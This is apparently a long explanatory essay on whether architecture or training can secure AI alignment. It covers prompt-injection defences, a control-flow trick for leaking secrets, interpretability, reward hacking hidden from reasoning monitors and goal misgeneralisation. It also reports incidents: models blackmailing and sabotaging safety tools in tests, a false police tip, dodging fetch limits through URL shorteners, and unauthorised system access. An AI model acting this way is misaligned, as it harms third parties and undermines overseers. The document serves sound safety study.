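CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes False and is marked secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and is never marked. The interpreter therefore treats the last line as depending only on public data and sends the email. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives. This trick dates from 1974. A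 stranger's email could not insert this program, because the privileged model never reads the email, but a privileged model with aims of its own could write it.

CaMeL has no proof comparable to seL4's, and the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues produced such a proof for LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. They proved in Lean that changing data an observer is not allowed to see does not change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except through whether the program finishes. Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, theirs compares two runs, but it compares probabilities because language models choose their words partly at random. The theorem covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, and holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

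On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. It did better partly because its programs may declare an untrusted value acceptable. Both successful attacks used this permission in the same task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. Forbidding such declarations blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying the bill when the file is genuine. To tell a genuine file from a replaced one, the agent would have to judge whether the contents look suspicious, which it can't do from the labels.

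*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that a CaMeL policy evaluates one tool call at a time, and it adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It also adds checks before the program runs. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command shell, through which many agents operate a computer.

### Separation inside the model

All these systems leave the language model as it is and control what surrounds it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried to put the separation into the network itself. The software marks each token as instruction or data according to its source, and the network rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

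(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation turns the list by 90 degrees without changing its length, so no information is lost. An attacker who writes an email cannot prevent the rotation, because the email program labels all emails as data.

The researchers built this into six models with 7 to 13 billion weights and trained them on ordinary examples of instructions, without any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models using ordinary markers. However, the model with the largest gain carried out 25% of legitimate instructions, down from 45%. On two sets of attacks hidden in text and code, average attack success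 rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. On another pair of benchmarks, they fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

These are large gains for such a simple change, but they fall well short of a guarantee. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, so the information about each token's role was present in the network. Yet on one benchmark, 41.3% of attacks on that model still succeeded, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE.

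An architectural guarantee has to hold for all weights w, and only one of these two statements does:

for all w: the embedding shows whether a token is data

for all w: the network does not obey commands in the data

The second is false because the network has to use the data. To summarise an email, it must let the email's words affect its output, and a command in the email can affect the output through the same connections. Cutting those connections would make the network immune to injections but unable to read email. Training therefore has to teach the network which kinds of influence to allow, using only examples. The weights could even learn to undo the rotation, though Zverev and colleagues found that this had not happened in their networks. They also found that giving injected commands the embeddings of instructions almost doubled how often the network obeyed them. The rotation therefore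 influenced whether the network obeyed a command but did not determine it, and the same limit may apply to networks whose internal structure people can read.

CaMeL's quarantined model cannot send an email, even if it follows every instruction it reads, because it has no connection to the mail program. ASIDE has no equivalent barrier, since the same network reads the data and chooses the action.

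Later methods separate the two roles better. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% on the measure that ASIDE's developers used, though the model still carried out 2.8% of the instructions placed in the data. In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues added adjustable gates to a model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others. Training can then reduce how much particular parts of the network draw on untrusted text. The strongest attacks of one adaptive kind succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended open model and 10% with the gates. When the researchers built ASIDE into the same model, it could barely use tools and completed at most 10% of AgentDojo tasks. They don't regard the gates as a complete defence. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, and some tasks, such as installing software, require an agent to follow instructions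 it finds in a document.

### What the checks leave to people and to the planner

People have to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds such rules hard to think through and doubts that ordinary users will manage. If the system asks for approval instead, users who see many such requests may start to approve everything.

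CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. If the user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model processes it as part of the request, and an instruction in the email can influence the program.

Separating instructions from data does not make the data true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call. False data can also reach the user directly. In one AgentDojo travel task, an attack succeeds if the agent quotes a planted hotel review word for word. No tool call violates a policy, but the user may book the hotel. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, which is reasonable for preventing leaks but not for preventing deception.

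These systems protect the privileged model from outsiders but assume that it tries to do what the user wants. Policies set some limits even if it doesn't. In LLMbda, if the tools carry the right checks and labels, a program that never declares untrusted data acceptable must comply with the policies, even if a fully compromised model wrote it. But suppose a company asks its agent to choose a supplier from an approved list and pay a deposit. If training has left the privileged model with a preference for one supplier, it can write a program that always picks that one, and every payment will pass the checks.

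## Sparse networks: does readable structure secure good behaviour?

A preference for one supplier would have to be somewhere in the privileged model's weights, and people who could read the weights might find it before the agent paid anyone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by studying a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. Some also change the architecture or the training to make the representations readable from the start. They hope that people could then make sure a model is aligned by inspecting it.

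### One weight in a thousand

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights (0.9, −0.05, 0.02, −0.7) would give (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). They gradually kept fewer weights during training, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method fixes the number of connections whatever the network learns, but training still determines which connections remain and what they compute.

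The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the part of the network that does each one. They did this by pruning. To delete a node, such as a neuron, they freeze it at its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. A search then minimises

error on the task + λ × number of nodes kept

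where λ sets the price of keeping a node. The remaining nodes, with the nonzero weights between them, are the circuit for that task.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token: k, which is high if the token opens a quotation, and v, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head gives each token j a share a_j of its attention, which grows with k_j, and adds up the values in those proportions. The opening mark gets nearly all the attention, so

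Σ a_j v_j ≈ v_opening

A positive result makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative result makes it predict a single mark. Freezing everything outside the circuits left the network able to do its tasks, but freezing only the circuits severely damaged its performance. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted code equally well.

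Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly treats the list as nested. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the network closes the list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the whole network and in dense models of similar ability. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment.

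Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team expects that sparse networks will probably never match the best dense ones, and suggests building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

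The three circuits that the team worked out by hand were also among the simplest, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, some nodes still served several functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But explaining individual weights still falls far short of explaining what a large model will do.

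### Units with names

Gao and colleagues had to work out what each node represents. In a concept bottleneck model, designers decide this in advance. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, the network has two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first stage, g, turns an input x into scores for named concepts, and the second, f, predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red beak" and "webbed feet". The architecture guarantees that the photograph affects the prediction only through the scores, but not that the score for "red beak" carries information only about the beak.

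Suppose a network has to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Correct yes-or-no answers are enough to classify those two digits. For the other eight, both answers are no, and four of the eight are odd, so if all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 20% + 40% = 60%. But the first stage usually produces scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may score 0.03 on "is a 4" where a 0 scores 0.001, and the second stage can learn to use that difference to tell odd from even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment of this kind by Mahinpei and colleagues that revealed such leakage of extra information through the scores.

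*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the label. Write I(A; B) for the amount of information that A gives about B. The concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

so that the score predicts the label better than the concept itself could. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a unit named "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model to recognise a person as male. Leakage doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, so nobody is likely to notice it unless they test for it.

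Such tests can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and measured almost no leakage in one of them, ECBM, but that was because ECBM predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a different test, in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts would have to guess. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second stage uses the exact scores. Designers can therefore reduce leakage, but they have to check for it after training, much as ASIDE's developers had to measure what their networks did with the rotated tokens.

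### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Sparse training would be less necessary if dense networks were readable, but for years most researchers thought they were not. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

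In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he found that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that start responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

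Several other studies support much of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

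*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured what share of their neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If that pattern continues, each neuron may be easy to describe while the computation as a whole becomes harder to follow.

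The disagreement is also partly about which part of the network to examine. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers pass along and add to, but not in the neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the separate assumption that each direction in a network's activity stands for one concept, and found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The evidence now favours Cammarata on individual neurons, but we can be less confident about how their contributions combine.

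### Good goals, prevented goals and visible goals

Readable structure might help with alignment by making a model's goals good, preventing bad goals from forming, or making goals visible. People who expect readable structure to improve safety do not always say which they mean, and the evidence for the three is very different.

There is no evidence that readable structure makes a network's goals good, and the quotation-mark circuit shows why we shouldn't expect it to. If we reverse the sign of the weights that turn the copied value into a prediction, the network will close double quotes with single ones and single quotes with double ones. The new circuit has the same 12 nodes and 9 connections and is just as easy to read. Sparsity limits how many weights are nonzero, but whether an answer is right also depends on their values. For an AI agent, "if the tests fail, fix the code" and "if the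 tests fail, edit the tests" could be equally simple circuits.

The idea that structure prevents bad goals from forming is a little more plausible. A network can't pursue a goal that depends on information it never receives. If a lending model's only concepts are income and debt, and they don't leak other information, it can't favour applicants who share the lender's religion, except as far as religion is related to income and debt. But that guarantee comes from what the bottleneck leaves out, and it would hold even if nobody could read the concepts. Sparse weights impose no comparable limit, since even a simple circuit can check for a condition and act on it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

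If Cammarata is right, ordinary networks provide further evidence against both ideas. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, some only in response to a hidden trigger. The models misbehaved even though Shone and Dunlap could identify readable neurons behind the trained behaviour.

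The same study is good evidence that structure can make goals visible, because the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also reports finding internal reasoning that does not appear in a model's output. The bracket circuit shows that reading a mechanism can reveal mistakes that nobody has yet observed.

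But a goal is harder to read in a network's structure than a quotation mark. None of the 20 tasks that Gao and colleagues used involves a goal, and they mention deception and goal-seeking only as subjects for later work. Suppose a programming agent has a neuron that is active when tests pass. An agent that aims to write working code needs that information as much as one that aims to pass tests by any means, so finding the neuron doesn't show which aim the agent has. One would have to trace how the neuron affects the agent's choices, including when bad code passes the tests or good code fails them.

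Those may be situations that nobody has thought to examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes in a reply to Goodfire that one of interpretability's original aims was to anticipate problems. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage, but the comparison is with random text. The result is impressive for ordinary text but is much weaker evidence about rare situations, where a hidden goal might matter most.

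### Training pressure on written reasoning

Even a readable channel may become less informative if training acts on it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. In October 2026 Google published an analysis of a training run in which training acted directly on this text.

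Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

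If the features in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. A model under such pressure can stop writing about its shortcuts, which may be easier to learn than not taking them.

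A penalty unrelated to shortcuts can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training penalised models for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, some learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A change of architecture can also take reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

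A circuit should be harder to falsify than written reasoning, because circuits produce the network's outputs and written reasoning is one of those outputs. A network can omit a shortcut from its text, but some part of it still has to compute the shortcut. However, people read circuits through labels and measurements, and training can make those inaccurate too. If developers penalised a network whenever a neuron labelled "edit the tests" was active, the network could learn to carry the same information in other neurons. The leaking concept "young" shows that a unit can acquire a second meaning even without a penalty. Any method that relies on readable intermediate steps faces this problem, including the explanation traces proposed for Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals.

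### Detecting and correcting faults

The best defence of readable structure is that it could let developers find and fix bad goals before release, even if it doesn't make goals good by itself. Similarly, being able to read source code doesn't prevent bugs, but it lets programmers find and fix them.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Understanding the bracket circuit allowed Gao and colleagues to predict which lists would cause errors. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. This suggests that a small readable model could help people correct an ordinary one, at least on a narrow task. Goodfire has a more ambitious long-term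 aim, which is to use interpretability to shape what a network learns during training. It calls this intentional design.

Readable neurons can also show that a correction has failed. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked the model questions could have missed this.

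The reply is a convincing case for building readable models, but it makes safety depend on what people do with them. Developers have to look in the right place, and they need an independent check that a correction changed the behaviour and not just the signal they were watching. They can find a single fault by understanding only the part of the network that contains it, but to rule out a bad goal they would have to understand every part that could support one. They also have to know what counts as a fault. If the purchasing agent's weights clearly showed a preference for one supplier, an engineer could remove it, but only the company could say whether it wanted that preference.

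## The same architecture with different training

To remove the purchasing agent's preference for one supplier, an engineer would change some of its weights but not its architecture. The repaired agent would have the same structure as before but different goals. Researchers run similar experiments in which they keep the architecture fixed, change only the training, and check whether the system's alignment changes.

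If two networks with the same architecture differ in alignment, then the architecture does not guarantee alignment, however well the better network behaves.

### A coin at the end of every level

The clearest early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

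This is goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation the agent keeps the abilities it learned in training but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The reward itself was correct, because the developers wanted the coin and paid only for the coin. The trouble was that a second goal fitted the training levels equally well. Let π be any policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Write V_coin(π) for the average reward that π earns for reaching the coin, and V_end(π) for what it would earn if the reward were for reaching the end of the level. On the training levels,

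V_coin(π) = V_end(π) for every π

The training algorithm would therefore have received the same rewards under either goal and made the same changes to the weights. If the developers had wanted an agent that runs to the end of each level, the same training run would have succeeded. Hard-wired costs, as in Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI, are one attempt to set the goal without relying on training.

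The architecture does not determine which of the two goals an agent learns either, since the same kind of network can learn both. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and more random levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and its agent could then find coins anywhere.

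The 2% result is surprising because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, and the baseline agent collected 55.50%. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent that ignores coins still gets about 55% of them, then placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels makes it miss the reward in only about 0.9% of all levels, which was apparently enough to change what the network learned to pursue.

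### Why the agents learned to move right

Nothing in the original levels favoured "move right" over "get the coin", yet agents trained from several random starting points consistently learned to move right. If the data did not determine which goal they learned, the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) must have had some influence. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias.

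Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, but the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The objects were placed randomly, so position could not explain the choice.

Even two parts of one agent can learn different things from the same training. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave the highest values to situations where the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. If the actor had been consistent with the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall even when the researchers made it permeable. Instead,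 the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The actor and the critic had learned from the same levels, and neither had learned to value the coin.

Some of these preferences make sense, since a goal may be easier to learn if it depends on simple features or if progress towards it comes more often than the reward does. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

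A bias can also persist despite some contrary evidence. In a version of the maze where the target was a piece of cheese, the researchers first kept the cheese in the upper right corner and then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

So it would be wrong to say that architecture has no effect on goals. A designer who understood these biases might choose a network that tends to learn the intended goal, and Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one possible approach. But a bias is a weaker claim than a guarantee:

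guarantee: for all w, the network has property P

bias: training with data D and optimiser A usually produces a w for which the network has property P

A bias depends on D and A, so changing either can remove it, as the random coins did. This is also why the proposal for Scientist AI includes a rule for its training. A bias is also only a tendency, and the maze agent did not choose the gem in 11% of cases. A preference for colour is good if the developers wanted yellow things and bad if they wanted lines, and which they wanted can't be determined from the network alone.

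Designers can sometimes turn a bias into a guarantee by withholding information, as with the lending model whose only concepts were income and debt. This would not have worked for the CoinRun agents, because an agent can keep moving right without any information about the coin. The designer also can't remove the agent's ability to move right, because it needs to move right to reach the coin in the training levels.

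### Cheating at code and sabotaging safety tools

A video game has few goals that a model could confuse with one another. A language model learns from far more varied material, and training it on one kind of task can change how it behaves on others.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training that encourages a narrow fault leads to many other kinds of misbehaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which the narrow fault was reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the company trained an experimental model on real coding environments it had used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

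CoinRun suggests one explanation. A model that cheats on a programming task might have learned to cheat on tasks like that one, or it might have learned, more generally, to put its score above what people want. Both fit the training examples, but only the second leads to sabotage. This explanation is plausible but not established. Whether or not it is correct, the developers could not have predicted from a list of the training tasks what else the model would start to do.

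If bad habits can spread from a narrow set of examples, good ones might too. Anthropic tested this on models it had already released.

### Advice on ethical dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop such behaviour. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

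The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, kept the answers in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced better answers by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to be honest or to respect human decisions, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers tended to explain the ethical reasons for refusing, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave.

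In a third set of training data, the AI faces no dilemma at all. A user could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The architecture was the same throughout:

| Additional training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
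|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and its effect carried over to other situations. On a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, whereas training on the imitation dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of that kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider the imitation dilemmas risky because they make the test results look better while leaving most of the problem in place.

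The improvement seems to have come mostly from the quality of the reasoning in the answers. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, even though the conversations were still about ethical advice.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in Claude's alignment training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In their view, when Claude faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from general text, including a good deal of science fiction. An experiment with a scenario about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude,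 even though the model's weights were the same.

The remedy, therefore, is to change those expectations. The team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller type of model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training by reward. Varying the training chats by adding descriptions of tools also improved test results slightly, even though the model never needed the tools.

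These good results are evidence against the view that alignment training only ever teaches a model to pass tests. But they come from training, and they have limits. The team doesn't fully understand why several of the methods work. It also does not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating, so they are not a cure for the emergent misalignment in the coding study. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, has a rate of 0% on the current tests, but the team says this does not guarantee safety in every situation.

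Later experience justifies that caution. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic described four more kinds of failure in AI agents, with examples such as altering records and hiding a change to a program. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the first method also failed to carry over and the successful ones took many attempts to find. Developers therefore have to test how far each improvement extends. Lindsey's team wants to use interpretability to anticipate such effects, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

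### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during automated testing at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the message as an invented eyewitness account. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

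The instructions, read literally, called for something like this. A form on a page suggests that the task is to complete it, and Claude did. Most people would have realised that the exercise was only practice and did not justify sending detectives a false lead. A list of forbidden actions would have prevented the tip only if its writer had thought of police forms or a broader category that included them.

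Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents the company found into four groups, one of which is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip fits this description less well than the other cases, because completing a form did not obviously get around any restriction. It looks more like Claude failed to ask what the task was for.

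Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. A structural remedy like this has the familiar form:

for all weights w and all instructions: nothing the model does reaches a real website

Without a connection, Claude could still invent witnesses, but no detective would hear from them. Removing the connection doesn't require anyone to foresee that a model might use police forms, and it would work equally well on a model with much worse intentions.

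Isolating a model from the internet requires the connection to be absent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The instructions did not block access, and they may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real computers as practice targets. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, and later scanned about 481 million transcripts to look for others.

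Partial restrictions are harder to get right. In another group of incidents, Claude got around limits on its webpage-fetching tool by using URL shorteners, which replace a web address with a shorter one. A developer could block that route and also forbid submitting forms outside a list of approved sites. But if a user had really witnessed a shooting and asked an agent to report it through the Philadelphia site, the agent would open the same page, fill in the same boxes and press the same button as Haiku 4.5 did. A rule about events has to allow both tips or block both, because the difference between them is whether the tip is true and whether somebody wants to send it.

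An agent that can use the web therefore has to learn from training to judge what its instructions are for. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says that clearer statements of the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. But ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so Anthropic also relies on alignment training and on classifiers, which are separate models that monitor for misbehaviour. According to Fortune, the company is changing Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", and training can do little more than that.

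It will be difficult to tell whether the change has worked. Haiku 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas described by Kutasov and colleagues. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often showed that it recognised the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios as tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in those tests to represent what it would do in a real situation of that kind. The police form was a real situation, but a much more ordinary one than the three scenarios.

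## LeCun's objective-driven AI and other hard-wired objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants designers to write a system's objectives into its architecture, where training can't change them. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) lists "controllable & safe" among the requirements for future AI and adds, "By design, not by fine-tuning." Anthropic, by contrast, is trying to correct Claude's behaviour with more training.

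Companies use additional training, called fine-tuning, to make a language model helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reports LeCun's objection that there may be no way to put guardrails around language models that people can't easily overcome. His alternative is objective-driven AI, a system that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, scores those predictions with a function its designers fixed in advance, and takes the action with the best score.

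LeCun's proposal is more ambitious than seL4 or CaMeL because he wants the architecture to determine the system's goals. seL4 and CaMeL limit what a component can do, regardless of its goals.

### How the system chooses an action

The fullest description is by LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper about a system that nobody had built. Its main parts are:

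- Perception: turns sensor data into a representation of the current state of the world.
- World model: predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.
- Actor: proposes sequences of actions.
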